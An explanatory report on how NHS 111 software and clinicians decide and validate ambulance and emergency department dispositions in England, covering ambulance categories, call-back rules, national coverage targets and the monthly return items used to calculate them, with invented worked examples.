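# Clinician validation of NHS 111 ambulance and emergency department decisions

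## How does NHS 111 decide that a caller needs an ambulance or an emergency department?

NHS 111 is the telephone number for people in England who need medical help soon but do not think they need to call 999. It replaced an older advice line, NHS Direct. The service began at four pilot sites and reached the last part of the country in 2014 (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*). Calls are answered by a call handler, officially called a health advisor, who usually has no clinical training. The call handler asks the caller questions from a program called NHS Pathways, and the answers lead to an outcome, which might be a pharmacist, a GP within two hours, an emergency department or an ambulance. When the outcome is an emergency department or one of the less urgent kinds of ambulance, a clinician will often speak to the caller and reassess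 the case before anyone acts on it, a step the NHS calls validation.

The service received 19,883,700 calls in the year to March 2026, about 54,500 a day, according to the revised count in *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) by NHS England, the national body that leads the health service. Those calls produced 17,555,800 final dispositions, or assessment outcomes, each of which specifies a type of service and a time limit for reaching it. Ambulances accounted for 2,089,700 dispositions (12%) and major emergency departments for 1,238,600 (7%). Major departments are consultant-led and open round the clock with full resuscitation facilities, or serve a single specialty such as eyes. Another 43% of dispositions were to primary care, mostly GPs, and 9% were self-care advice.

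The monthly statistics give a higher figure for emergency departments because they include other treatment centres. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026) reports that 11.5% of triaged calls in June 2026 went to the ambulance service and 15.0% ended with advice to attend an "emergency treatment centre" (ETC), a statistical group that combines these centres with major emergency departments. Provisional figures for July from NHS England (2026) were 11.5% and 15.5%.

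The annual shares describe where callers ended up after any conversation with a clinician, so they do not show how often the software initially recommended an ambulance or an emergency department. Clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls that year.

### The questions

Ambulance services, private companies, not-for-profit organisations and NHS trusts provide NHS 111 in different areas. According to an undated parliamentary answer from the Department of Health and Social Care, their call handlers get ten weeks of training, including supervised practice, and the NHS Pathways licence also requires enough clinicians on each shift to supervise them.

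NHS Pathways is a set of linked question sequences that run from the most dangerous possibilities to the least. According to NHS England's *How it works*, a call starts in Module 0, with questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting. Module 0 also covers a few conditions that callers tend to name themselves, such as heart attack, stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), because callers who name one are often right. A serious enough answer triggers an emergency ambulance and ends the questions.

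Module 1 opens with a picture of a human body that matches the patient's age and sex. The call handler picks the area where the main or worst symptom is, and the software brings up the questions for that area. If there is no single worst symptom, the call handler should ask a clinician for advice. Each answer determines the next question, until the software reaches a disposition, the call ends early or a clinician takes over. Module 2 is open only to trained clinicians, who can use it to review a call that a call handler has already assessed.

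NHS 111 triage questions are meant to rule out possibilities, starting with the worst, not to diagnose the patient. Pilbery and colleagues describe the triage as continuing until a relevant symptom "cannot be safely excluded", at which point the software assigns the level of care that symptom requires. Someone with bad indigestion may well give the same answers about chest pain as someone with a heart attack, and if so, both are assigned the same level of care.

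It also follows that a long list of questions usually means a mild outcome. The NHS tells users of NHS 111 online this. The website uses the same algorithm as the telephone service, but patients read the questions themselves. On the telephone, the median time from the start of triage to the end of the care advice was just under six minutes (338 seconds) in July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026).

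### Why the software leans towards urgent care

Triage can rate a patient's need as less urgent than it turns out to be (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). A system that works by exclusion will produce a lot of over-triage, and this is mostly deliberate.

Suppose that leaving a dangerous condition at home does 100 times as much harm as sending an ambulance to someone who did not need one. (The ratio is made up.) If a caller has a probability *p* of being in danger, the expected harm is 100 × *p* without an ambulance and 1 × (1 − *p*) with one. Sending an ambulance therefore does less harm whenever *p* is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. For callers just above that threshold, about 99 in every 100 ambulances go to people who turn out not to have needed them, even though the rule is working as it should. A high rate of over-triage is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad software.

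The other reason is that call handlers have little information. They cannot see or examine the patient, and ten weeks of training gives them little basis for deciding that a worrying answer is probably nothing. The people who wrote the questions also lacked established guidance in some areas. Latif, a member of the clinical team, wrote in the blog post *NHS Pathways* that "there is no 'guidebook' for remote clinical triage" and described building the tool from clinical expertise and whatever sources the team could find. With poor information, many callers who are in no danger look the same as the few who are, so the cautious rule sends them all for emergency care. A clinician who rings back can get better information, but a missed emergency is still worse than a wasted journey.

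Over-triage mainly disadvantages other people. When ambulances are short, sending one unnecessarily makes someone else wait longer. NHS England makes this argument in its *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) for settling suitable calls by telephone, so that ambulances go first to the sickest. The concern dates from the start of NHS 111. Pilbery and colleagues cite an evaluation of the four pilot sites which found that the new service increased ambulance activity but had no significant effect on emergency departments. Over-triaged patients may also spend hours in a waiting room with something a pharmacist could have dealt with.

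Under-triage is harder to count, because it only comes to light if the patient gets worse or seeks care elsewhere. Pilbery and colleagues followed up 56,102 calls from the Bradford and Airedale area in 2021 that had ended with a primary care disposition, and found 9,290 emergency department attendances within 72 hours. Only 1,029 of these (11%) were avoidable, meaning that the patient received no investigation, treatment or referral that needed a major department. In the rest, patients did receive such care, though the software had directed them to a GP or similar service. This suggests that some callers with a primary care disposition go on to need a hospital. It is limited evidence of under-triage, however, because fewer than half of the callers had primary care as their first contact afterwards, and an illness can change a good deal in three days.

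### Ambulance categories

Each ambulance disposition has a category that sets how quickly a vehicle should arrive. England has four main categories. The table compares the standards in the 2026/27 specification with ambulance services' actual response times in July 2026, taken from NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). The "9 in 10" columns give the time within which nine out of ten patients should get, or did get, a response.

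| Category | Standard: average | Standard: 9 in 10 | July 2026: average | July 2026: 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min | 14 min 23 s |
| 2, emergency | 18 min | 40 min | 29 min 49 s | 1 h 1 min |
| 3, urgent | none | 2 h | 1 h 51 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 4, less urgent | none | 3 h | 2 h 25 min | 5 h 37 min |

NHS England has temporarily raised the 18-minute target for Category 2 to 30 minutes (NHS Providers, 2026), and the July average was just under that. Category 3 has no formal standard for the average. NHS England asks services to aim for an hour or less (*Ambulance Quality Indicators*, 2026), but the actual average was nearly two hours.

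People in the field call Categories 3 and 4 "low acuity", where acuity means the severity and urgency of a patient's condition. But Wilson (2026), in *Call Rates, Acuity and Outcomes Across Deprivation Quintiles*, also counts as lower-acuity Category 5, which covers calls that will probably end in telephone advice or a referral rather than an ambulance. Low acuity does not mean trivial, since Category 3 is officially called "urgent" and includes patients who need a crew, though not within minutes.

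Clinicians decide in advance which answers lead to which category, and they revise these decisions. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 51.2.0* records one recent update, which followed a review of the coding for labour and childbirth. A baby born at full term before the ambulance arrives now gets a Category 2 response.

An ambulance service must treat a case passed on by NHS 111 like any 999 call. It may not put the patient in a separate queue for more checking just because the call began with 111. In many areas, the patient would have been asked much the same questions after dialling 999, because ambulance services there also use NHS Pathways to triage 999 calls. They triaged 6.3 million calls this way in the twelve months to July 2026. BBC News' *'Public defib advice change could cost lives'* (2026) reports that Yorkshire Ambulance Service began using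 NHS Pathways for 999 calls in May 2025. Wilson explains that it had previously used a rival product, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System, for those calls, while its NHS 111 service already used NHS Pathways. Studies of clinicians re-assessing 999 calls in these areas are therefore relevant to NHS 111, because both services use the same software.

### The clinical assessment service

The clinicians who re-assess NHS 111 callers work in a clinical assessment service (CAS), a pool of staff who work remotely. The organisation that runs the CAS may not be the one that answered the call. A 2017 national specification pushed for this service, calling for enough clinicians to support the call handlers.

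The clinicians in the pool vary by provider. ELMS's *Clinical Assessment Service* mentions senior nurses, pharmacists and GPs, who can issue prescriptions for collection at a local pharmacy. Practice Plus Group, which has run several of these services, lists GPs, advanced nurse practitioners, paramedics, mental health nurses, dental nurses and prescribing pharmacists. One caller might therefore hear from a GP and another with the same disposition from a paramedic, and the two clinicians might not always reach the same view.

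At ELMS, a case may go to the CAS when the first assessment points to a Category 3 or 4 ambulance, an emergency department or an urgent face-to-face appointment. The ambulance and emergency department cases matter most nationally, and NHS England sets targets for the share of these callers whom a clinician must assess.

### One caller

Janet, an imaginary caller, is 61 and lives alone. She has slipped off her back step and hurt her ankle, and she is sitting on the kitchen floor with her phone. The questions below follow the order NHS Pathways uses, but their wording is invented.

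The call handler begins with Module 0, which checks for emergencies that could lead the handler to send an ambulance within the first minute or so of the call. Janet's answers rule these out. She is awake, talking and breathing normally. She is not choking and has not had a fit. She remembers the wet step and the fall, and does not think this is a heart attack or a stroke.

The call handler then uses the body map for an adult woman. Janet also has a graze on her hand, but her ankle is plainly worse, so the call handler selects the ankle and then an injury. The call handler first asks questions to check for damage that could lead to heavy blood loss or the loss of her foot. Janet says that the ankle isn't bleeding heavily and that she can't see bone. Asked whether the foot is cold or has lost feeling, she touches her toes and says they feel normal.

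The call handler asks Janet whether her ankle is bent out of its usual shape, but she can't tell because it is so swollen. The call handler then asks whether she can put any weight on it, and she says she has tried twice and it gave way both times. When asked, she says there is no one with her who could help her up and drive her to hospital.

A broken ankle or a bad sprain would produce these answers, and the call handler has no questions left that would tell them apart. Because the software cannot rule out the serious injury and Janet cannot get herself off the floor, the disposition is a Category 3 ambulance.

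## What does the clinician do on a validation call?

The call handler's screen now shows a Category 3 ambulance for Janet, but in a case like hers, the call handler often passes the case to a clinician instead of sending the request straight to the ambulance service. The disposition stays on hold until the clinician has dealt with it. Sometimes the call handler puts the caller on hold and transfers the call live to the clinician, which is known as a "warm transfer". Otherwise the case joins a queue and a clinician rings back.

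Providers time the wait using the rules in NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026). The clock starts when the software reaches the ambulance disposition and the call handler queues or transfers the call. It stops when the clinician starts speaking to Janet. The wait counts as zero for callers who have a clinician on the line from the start.

Local services largely decide how soon the clinician should ring. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Service Specification* (2017) requires the NHS 111 service, the CAS and the ambulance service to agree a local procedure for validating ambulance and emergency department dispositions. The procedure must cover which dispositions go to a clinician, the order of the queue, the time limits for calling back and what staff do when they miss a time limit. Staff must also identify callers who seem at higher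 risk than usual, flag them in the queue and, if necessary, hand them over by voice as well as electronically.

An appendix gives guideline call-back times that areas could adopt once local clinicians had agreed. A clinician should call back within 15 minutes if someone has refused an ambulance or has swallowed or inhaled something toxic, and within 30 minutes if someone has refused to go to an emergency department. All of these callers previously went straight to a clinician by live transfer. The appendix sets no time for callers who accept the ambulance, as Janet does, so her limit depends on where she lives. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025-26* include the share of call-backs in which a clinician assesses the caller within the agreed time.

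### What the clinician knows

The clinician begins with the call handler's record of the caller's details and answers. NHS England also wants the call handler to open with a general question, such as "how can we help you today", and to write down the reply. What callers wanted when they rang affects what they do with the advice.

Clinicians can also open the patient's Summary Care Record, which call handlers cannot. According to NHS England's *OPEL 2024* (2024), guidance on managing busy periods in NHS 111, the record lists at least current medicines, allergies and past reactions to medicines. Unless the patient has objected, it also covers long-term conditions, significant medical history and communication needs. This information can change how a clinician judges a symptom. For instance, a knock on the head is more worrying in someone who takes a blood thinner, and the record will list the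 blood thinner even if the caller does not mention it.

Providers often keep "special patient notes" on some of the people in their area, with more detail than the Summary Care Record can hold. When services are busy, calls may go to a provider elsewhere in the region or the country, and the notes may not go with them, so a clinician helping another area may know less about a patient than the local team would.

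Like the call handler, the clinician cannot examine anyone, although a video link may show how pale or breathless a patient is. The clinician has to rely on callers to describe symptoms or do simple checks under instruction, and callers leave things out. The 2017 specification gives an example, based on feedback from service users, of a 14-year-old boy who rings about his mother's depression. The call handler brings in a clinician, they talk to him about whether anyone is at risk, and they find no need for immediate action. He does not mention that he had been self-harming that morning, and the service has no access to records about him as his mother's carer.

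### Software, and the freedom to depart from it

NHS England divides the clinicians into "clinical advisors", who use NHS Pathways, and others, who do not. A clinical advisor using the standard version works through fixed questions, as a call handler does. The advisor can still use judgement in choosing the answers, but the software determines the disposition from them. For example, a nurse who asks more about what a caller means by "chest pain" may enter a different answer from the call handler's, and the software will then reach a different disposition.

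NHS Pathways also comes in a looser version, Pathways Clinical Consultation Support (PaCCS), which NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process* lists as a product for clinicians giving remote advice. Harley's *Pathways Clinical Consultation Support (PaCCS)* (2025) explains that it has the same clinical content but uses templates to guide the clinician through a consultation, instead of a script of questions and answers. The clinician can use it to send an ambulance, search for local services or give home care advice.

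Some services use Odyssey, a separate program for clinicians. The clinician selects the outcome at the end, and it is recorded separately from the call handler's code, so researchers can compare the two. A clinician may also work without a script, taking a history much as a GP would in a surgery and following the relevant guidelines.

In NHS 111, clinicians may go beyond all of these tools. They must train on the software their service uses, but NHS England says their practice must not be "restricted to solely operating within the scope" of it. Where no protocol fits the case, they should rely on "mature clinical experience". They should also be able to search for a wider range of services than the software's disposition brings up.

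The service must record all of the clinician's advice in a way that identifies the clinician and lets others retrieve it for review. It must also collect the outcome, and it keeps a voice recording of the call. The 2017 list of what a validation procedure must contain does not include the clinician's reason for departing from the software, although general record-keeping rules also apply. A reviewer may therefore have to work out from the notes or the recording why a clinician chose a GP appointment instead of an ambulance.

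### Confirming or changing the disposition

After the assessment, the clinician confirms the disposition, downgrades it to a less urgent one, or upgrades it to a more urgent one. A change is called a reversal if the caller no longer gets an ambulance or no longer has to go to an emergency department. Some reversals close the case during the call, with advice on self-care.

Since April 2026 NHS England has collected a fuller breakdown of where these callers end up. Someone with a Category 3 or 4 ambulance disposition may move up to Category 1 or 2, or go instead to an ETC, primary care, another service or self-care. Someone with an ETC disposition may also end up with an ambulance of any category. Upgrades are an intended part of the job. Mastercall takes Category 3 and 4 and emergency department cases from NHS 111 in Greater Manchester, and its *Service on a page* (2022) lists "ambulance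 upgrades when appropriate" among the objectives.

If the clinician confirms an emergency department disposition, the caller may get an arrival time. Under NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Service Specification addendum*, which dates from the coronavirus pandemic, callers with a one-hour disposition go straight away, and those with a longer disposition get a later two-hour slot. The service should also explain what to do if symptoms get worse and, where it can, confirm the referral by text message.

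### When the clinician does not get through

If no clinician has rung by the time limit, the 2017 NHS 111 specification leaves the next step to the local procedure. Releasing the original disposition protects a patient who needs the ambulance, but the check will only have delayed it. Continuing to hold the case may still avoid an unnecessary ambulance journey, though a seriously ill patient could get worse during the wait.

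If there are too many cases in the queue, NHS England expects providers to find more clinicians and share their queues with the wider CAS before asking for regional help. The extra clinicians should come from across NHS 111, the CAS and local single points of access, which direct patients to community services. Regions could also plan call answering and clinical queues together, but in late 2024 most areas had yet to do so.

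If the patient doesn't answer, the clock on an ambulance disposition keeps running, because it stops only when the clinician starts speaking to the caller. For callers whose original disposition was simply to speak to a clinician, NHS England stops the clock at the first attempt, even if nobody answers.

### Validation in a 999 control room

Ambulance services validate calls too. NHS 111 validates a case before it reaches the ambulance service, whereas a 999 control room validates cases already on its own list, including those from NHS 111. A second clinician may therefore ring Janet even after the first has confirmed her ambulance, provided that the control room did not select her case because she had called 111. NHS England wants patients to have only one clinical assessment wherever possible.

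Control rooms add a step before the call, in which a clinician called a clinical navigator quickly scans the eligible cases for those that might do better with a telephone assessment. Some Category 2 cases are eligible, as are all Category 3 and 4 cases except those that a national advisory group has ruled out on safety grounds. Ambulance services use the term "hear and treat" for cases that a control room settles by telephone advice or referral without sending a vehicle. Under NHS England's *Ambulance Conveyance Management* (2024), a list of requirements for 999 software, the clinician should have a menu of alternatives that includes booking a taxi, advising patients to make their own way and passing them to community services.

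Clinicians in control rooms officially have less freedom than those in NHS 111. They must all use decision-support software, and any formal change of category must follow the software's result. Under NHS England's ambulance data rules, a clinician who is worried about a Category 3 patient may have the service treat the patient as more urgent even if the software does not produce a higher category, but the response-time clock keeps running from the original call. If the software does produce a higher category, the clock restarts when the clinician makes the change.

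The time limits are also more exact for Category 2. Dispatchers leave an eligible Category 2 case alone for up to five minutes while a navigator reviews it, and for another ten if the navigator chooses it for validation. The case then returns automatically to its original place in the dispatch list. Where there are enough clinicians, a navigator may review the case again and keep it in the queue. Under extreme pressure, a service can extend the limits to 10 and 30 minutes. Under the same rules, an ambulance for a Category 3 or 4 case may have to wait for the clinician, but there is no equivalent limit.

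Calls about an overdose or a threat of suicide are an exception. NHS England's *999 overdose and suicidal ideation calls* (2023) requires the dispatch system to give a warning when such a call in Category 3 or 5 has gone 30 minutes without a clinical review. Another automatic step follows at 40 minutes if there has still been no review and no clinician has reached the patient. If an ambulance becomes free during the review, dispatchers must send it without waiting for the result.

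Services may also hold low-acuity patients overnight until a daytime service opens, once a clinician decides this is safe. If the patient does not answer the follow-up call in the morning, NHS England requires the service to upgrade the case and send someone.

### Category 5 calls

A Category 5 call should end in advice or a referral, with an ambulance only as a fallback. If no clinician rings back and the service sends an ambulance, the case becomes Category 3 in the ambulance data, and the response time is still measured from the original call. For example, if a call handler codes a call as Category 5 at 10:00, no clinician is free to ring back, and an ambulance arrives at 13:00, the service must report a Category 3 response time of three hours. Nine out of ten Category 3 patients should get a response within two hours.

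This rule covers only reporting and does not require anyone to send an ambulance. NHS England counts these defaults separately from patients a clinician has assessed and upgraded to Category 3. The defaults also include cases where there was no suitable service to refer the patient to. Before October 2022, all of them stayed in Category 5. Category 3 figures since then therefore include some patients who were first assessed as less urgent and got an ambulance because no clinician or other service was available.

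### Callers who start online

When people use NHS 111 Online, the clinician has only the answers they gave on the website. If those answers point to an emergency department visit, the website can either advise them to go, with the option to book a slot, or offer a call-back from a clinician. In the pandemic addendum, NHS England urged areas that did not yet offer call-backs to consider them.

Users cannot request a call-back themselves. According to NHS 111's *If you are waiting for a callback from 111*, nurses ring the people with the most serious symptoms first. Someone whose call is late should keep waiting if nothing has changed. If the symptoms get worse, the user should go through the online questions again or ring 111, but should always ring if the patient is a child under five. NHS England counts the people who accept a call-back separately from those who then speak to a clinician,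 because some who accept never speak to one.

### Two endings for Janet

A paramedic from the CAS rings Janet 25 minutes after her call. She is still on the kitchen floor. (Both endings are invented.) The paramedic has the call handler's notes and Janet's Summary Care Record, which lists a medicine for osteoporosis, a condition that weakens the bones.

In one ending, the paramedic asks her to compare her feet, and she says the injured one points outwards. Her toes are warm and she can feel them, so the paramedic sees no reason to upgrade the case. But she cannot shuffle as far as a chair, and with weak bones and a foot out of line, a fracture is likely. The paramedic confirms the Category 3 ambulance and tells her to keep the leg still and to ring 999 if the foot turns cold or numb. The paramedic then sends the request to the ambulance service, where it joins the 999 calls.

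In the other ending, the foot is straight. The paramedic talks Janet through getting up onto a chair, and after a rest she manages a few steps. She still needs an X-ray because of her osteoporosis, but she may not need an ambulance to get there. The call handler had asked whether anyone with her could drive her, and she had truthfully said no. The paramedic asks whether anyone could come round, and Janet thinks of a neighbour with a car. The paramedic books her into an urgent treatment centre that afternoon. This is a reversal because no ambulance goes, although the national figures will record her as a caller sent to an ETC. If the neighbour had been away, the paramedic might have had to confirm the ambulance, even though the injury was the same.

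## Which decisions must a clinician check, and what do the official figures count?

NHS England now expects a clinician to check most ETC dispositions and most Category 3 and 4 ambulance dispositions, taken together. Janet's disposition, a Category 3 ambulance, is in the second group. NHS England has no such target for Category 1 and 2 ambulances.

### From local practice to national targets

The 2017 specification left local organisations to agree which dispositions to validate, so whether callers heard from a clinician depended partly on where they lived. The pandemic addendum introduced a national rule for emergency department dispositions in December 2020. It also set up NHS 111 First, a programme that encouraged people to contact NHS 111 before going to an emergency department. Social distancing had reduced the space in waiting rooms, and about 70% of attendances were walk-ins, so NHS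 England wanted people to come only if they had to.

Many NHS 111 providers were already validating some of their emergency department dispositions. The addendum told providers to validate as many suitable ones as possible, for both telephone and online patients. They could leave out cases in which the software's codes suggested that a clinician was "unlikely to change the outcome", such as a dislocated shoulder that needs putting back. The addendum did not set a number, so a service with few clinicians could check few callers and still say it was validating as many as it could.

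NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* (2023), which lists the performance indicators for 2023/24, set a standard of at least 75% for Category 3 and 4 dispositions and at least 50% for ETC dispositions. NHS England amended the indicators in 2025 and again in 2026. The current standards are much higher, and ETC dispositions no longer have a separate one.

| In force | Category 3 and 4 ambulance | Emergency department or ETC |
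|---|---|---|
| December 2020 (NHS 111 First) | not covered by the rule | as many suitable emergency department dispositions as possible |
| 2023/24 | at least 75% | at least 50% of ETC dispositions |
| From April 2026 | at least 95% | at least 80% of ETC and Category 3 and 4 dispositions combined |

NHS England has often announced the year's indicators after the year had started. It sent out the 2022/23 set in August 2022 (NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2022/23* (2022)). A letter dated 9 May 2025 applied the 2025/26 set retrospectively from 1 April (NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/6* (2025)). Services could not have planned their staffing for the first weeks of those years around the new indicators. The 2026/27 document came closer to the start of the year, with an update dated 2 April (NHS England's *Integrated urgent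 care* (2026)).

Ambulance services have a separate, broader aim for the calls in their own control rooms. In the parliamentary answer *Ambulance Services* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth described work to ensure that clinicians navigate and validate all Category 3 and 4 calls, and triage them where appropriate. A control room's check on a patient who came from NHS 111 should not count towards the NHS 111 targets, because NHS England collects the figures for those targets only from NHS 111 and the CAS.

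### The two formulas

Providers send NHS England a monthly return in which every count has a code. Four of the codes are enough to calculate both coverage rates:

- E19 is the number of calls initially given a Category 3 or 4 ambulance disposition.
- E20 is the number of those calls that receive remote clinical intervention.
- E26 is the number of calls initially given an ETC disposition.
- E27 is the number of those calls that receive remote clinical intervention.

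The first target is for E20/E19 to be at least 95%, and the second is for (E27 + E20)/(E26 + E19) to be at least 80%. In 2023/24 the second formula was E27/E26, with a standard of 50%.

In an invented example, an area has 100 ambulance dispositions and 300 ETC dispositions in a week. If clinicians speak to 95 of the ambulance callers, the area meets the first target exactly. Those 95 checks also count towards the second target, which requires 320 checks out of 400, so the area needs another 225 from the ETC callers, or 75% of them. If clinicians speak to all 100 ambulance callers, the area needs only 220 ETC checks, or 73%.

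Under the 2023/24 standards, the same area would have needed 75 ambulance checks and 150 ETC checks, a total of 225. It now needs 320, an increase of 42%. In an area like this one, most of the extra work (75 of the 95 extra checks) is with ETC callers, who are on their way to an emergency department or treatment centre, although the higher ambulance percentage is the more noticeable change.

Pooling also makes the second target easier to meet in some areas than in others. Two areas might both check 95% of ambulance dispositions and 70% of ETC dispositions, so ETC callers would have the same chance of speaking to a clinician in each. If ambulance dispositions made up a quarter of the pool in one area and half in the other, the first would fail with a combined rate of 76% and the second would pass with 82.5%.

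The formulas do not adjust for the cases that NHS 111 First allowed services to skip. Unless the list of qualifying disposition codes excludes those cases, skipping them lowers a service's coverage rate. When the threshold was 50%, this hardly mattered, because a service could leave half of its ETC dispositions unchecked and still pass. In the invented area above, it can now leave only about a quarter unchecked. If more than a quarter of ETC callers clearly need to attend, clinicians will have to ring some of them for the service to pass.

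Higher coverage can also lower the reversal rate without any change in how clinicians decide. For example, a service might have 100 ETC dispositions, half doubtful and half clear-cut, and clinicians who would reverse 50% of the doubtful ones and 10% of the clear-cut ones. If they check only the doubtful half, they reverse 25 out of 50, or 50%. If they check all 100, they reverse 30, or 30%, which spares five more people a trip despite the lower rate. Comparisons of reversal rates between services or years should therefore include the coverage rates.

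### What counts as a check

In these figures, remote clinical intervention means that a clinician spoke to the caller "at any point during the call". NHS England includes calls that a call handler transfers to a clinician, calls that a clinician returns later, and calls that a clinician answers directly, which it describes as "front ended".

If a nurse answers the call, goes through the questions and arrives at a Category 3 ambulance, the call goes into both E19 and E20, so it counts as covered although nobody has re-assessed the disposition. The words "at any point" also seem to cover a clinician who joins briefly to help with one question before the software has reached a disposition. The coverage rate therefore measures how many callers spoke to a clinician, which is not quite the same as how many had their disposition validated.

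Under the definition, a call counts only if a clinician has spoken to the caller. It does not count if a clinician rings three times and nobody answers, or if the caller gives up waiting and dials 999 before speaking to a clinician. To reach 95%, a service can miss only five in every 100 ambulance callers for all reasons combined, including a shortage of clinicians.

The definition does not specify a profession, grade or software. Elsewhere in the same collection, NHS England counts a call as clinically assessed whether or not the clinician used NHS Pathways, so a paramedic working through the software's questions and a GP taking a history in the usual way would each add one to the total. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection* (2025) used the same wording the year before. The list of changes for 2026/27 includes only the items on outcomes, so the April 2026 revision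 raised the required amount of contact but did not change the definition of contact.

Neither formula includes people who use NHS 111 Online. The 2025 specification has a separate, more lenient measure for them, and its denominator includes only people with an ETC disposition who have agreed to a call-back and given their details. This excludes anyone who ignores the offer and drives to hospital. The telephone denominator includes every caller with an ETC disposition, whether or not they are willing to speak to a clinician.

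### Where the coverage rates appear

NHS England publishes the indicators monthly in a spreadsheet. Its *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (IUCADC inc. NHS111) Statistics* (2026) lists an edition that runs from April 2025 to July 2026. The short statistical note for June 2026, which a journalist or board member is more likely to open, does not include coverage among its headline figures.

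The closest figure in that note is the share of all triaged calls in which the caller spoke to a clinician. According to NHS England, it was 45.5% in June 2026, up from 44.2% a year earlier. This share includes many callers whose first disposition was neither an ambulance nor an ETC, so it is not a coverage rate and does not show that services are missing their targets by a wide margin. If 45 of every 100 triaged callers speak to a clinician, and 25 of the 100 started with a disposition that should be checked, the 45 could include all of the 25 or none of them, so coverage could be anything from 0% to 100%. The small rise over the year does not show the trend in coverage either, since it could have come entirely from other callers.

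Coverage figures are also published later than the main call figures, because the provisional statistics use only items that providers submit weekly, and the four items in the formulas are submitted monthly. NHS England's *IUCADC Publication Timetable 2026 27* (2026) lists 12 November 2026 for the full September data and 10 December for October's.

E19, E20, E26 and E27 kept their definitions when the formula changed in April 2026, so anyone comparing years can calculate E27/E26 before and after the change to see whether ETC coverage rose, whatever happened to the pooled rate. The same calculation shows whether an area is meeting the pooled target mainly through its ambulance callers.

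Comparing areas is harder because one organisation in each area, the lead data supplier, submits the figures for everybody but may not run all of the services. NHS England warns that individual parts of a service may perform very differently, and it publishes suppliers' notes on missing and incomplete data with the spreadsheet. It revises the figures, usually every six months, and did not publish the revised figures for October 2025 to March 2026 until August.

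Even an accurate low rate would not show who was responsible. NHS England classes both coverage indicators as measures of the local system, not of the organisation that answers the telephone. Call handlers may not be passing cases on, the CAS may be short of clinicians, or there may be a fault in how cases are sent between organisations' computers. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates these services, may consider the indicators when it reviews a provider, but it would first need to find out why the rate was low.

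### Credit for contact, whatever the result

NHS England says it set both targets because services need to assure themselves that ambulance and ETC dispositions are appropriate. But the formulas count conversations, so a service gets the same credit whether the clinician confirms the ambulance, cancels it or asks for a faster one. Neither formula has a time limit (call-backs have their own target), so a conversation after four hours counts as much as one after four minutes.

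There is a good argument for leaving the result of the check out of the target. If services had to reverse, say, 60% of ambulance dispositions, a clinician whose service was behind for the month would have a reason to talk callers out of an ambulance. Confirming a disposition is often the right decision and should not count as a failure. But the easiest way to reach 95% is to make the calls short. A hurried clinician who repeats the call handler's questions and accepts the same answer meets the target but probably adds very little.

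One of the 2023/24 indicators did depend on the result. At least 15% of calls triaged by clinicians were supposed to end in self-care advice. NHS England explained that services were meant to manage more callers without referring them elsewhere. The indicator covered all calls triaged by clinicians, not only those with an ambulance or ETC disposition. NHS England has since cut the list from 14 indicators to six, dropping this one and the standard that clinicians should assess at least half of all triaged calls. It still reports the share of callers advised on self-care after a clinician's assessment, which was 14.4% in June 2026, but there is no longer a national standard for it.

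### What the return records about outcomes

Providers already had to report some outcomes of clinicians' calls with callers before 2026, under four items in the 2025/26 return. For callers who started with a Category 3 or 4 ambulance, E23 counted those who moved up to Category 1 or 2, and E24 counted those who no longer got an ambulance. For callers who started with an ETC disposition, E28 counted those who got an ambulance instead, and E29 counted those who ended up with something less urgent than an ambulance or ETC.

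These were enough to calculate basic reversal rates (E24/E20 for ambulances and E29/E27 for ETCs), but not to tell where the callers went. Since April 2026, providers have had to fill in eleven more items, E35 to E45, and NHS England has dropped E28. The table shows which item covers each outcome before and after the change.

| Outcome after speaking to a clinician | Started as Category 3 or 4: before | Started as Category 3 or 4: now | Started as ETC: before | Started as ETC: now |
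|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 or 2 ambulance | E23 | E23 | E28 | E40 |
| Category 3 or 4 ambulance | none | none | E28 | E41 |
| ETC | E24 | E35 | none | none |
| Primary care | E24 | E36 | E29 | E42 |
| Another service | E24 | E37 | E29 | E43 |
| Self-care | E24 | E39 | E29 | E45 |
| Other outcome | E24 | E38 | E29 | E44 |

E24 and E29 remain as totals. E24 should equal the sum of E35 to E39, and E29 the sum of E42 to E45, so analysts can use these sums to check whether a provider has filled in the return properly.

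E35 is probably the most useful addition. In the second ending to Janet's story, a neighbour drives her to an urgent treatment centre. The old return would have counted her in E24, along with people a clinician had told to rest at home. Both outcomes avoid an ambulance journey, but Janet still needs a member of staff and an X-ray machine when she arrives. E35 makes it possible to count avoided ambulance journeys separately from avoided visits. For ETC callers, the split between E40 and E41 separates upgrades to a Category 1 or 2 ambulance from upgrades to a Category 3, which are for much less urgent problems.

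"Another service" includes same day emergency care, a hospital service that patients can use without going through the emergency department. If the clinician moves a caller from an ETC to one of these units, the caller counts in E43, and so in the reversal total, but still goes to hospital that day.

No item counts confirmed dispositions, so they have to be calculated: E20 − E23 − E24 for ambulances, and E27 − E29 − E40 − E41 for ETCs. The ambulance calculation counts patients who move between Category 3 and Category 4 as confirmed, although the response standards for the two categories differ by an hour.

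E20 also includes calls that clinicians answered themselves, which can distort both the coverage rate and the reversal rate. Suppose that, out of 100 Category 3 and 4 dispositions, clinicians took 20 of the calls from the start and later rang 75 of the other 80 callers. Coverage is 95%. If the clinicians reversed 30 of the 75 decisions and none of their own 20, E24/E20 is 30 out of 95, or 32%. Among the callers who got a second assessment, the rate was 40%. None of the items from E19 to E45 separates the two groups, so the distortion cannot be corrected using the published counts.

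## How often do clinicians reverse advice to attend an emergency department?

Four GPs who reviewed NHS 111 calls in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in late 2014 reversed advice to attend an emergency department in about 73% of cases. This is the clearest figure, but it is old and local. NHS England now collects the counts needed to calculate a national rate but does not include one in its headline statistics.

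### Current figures

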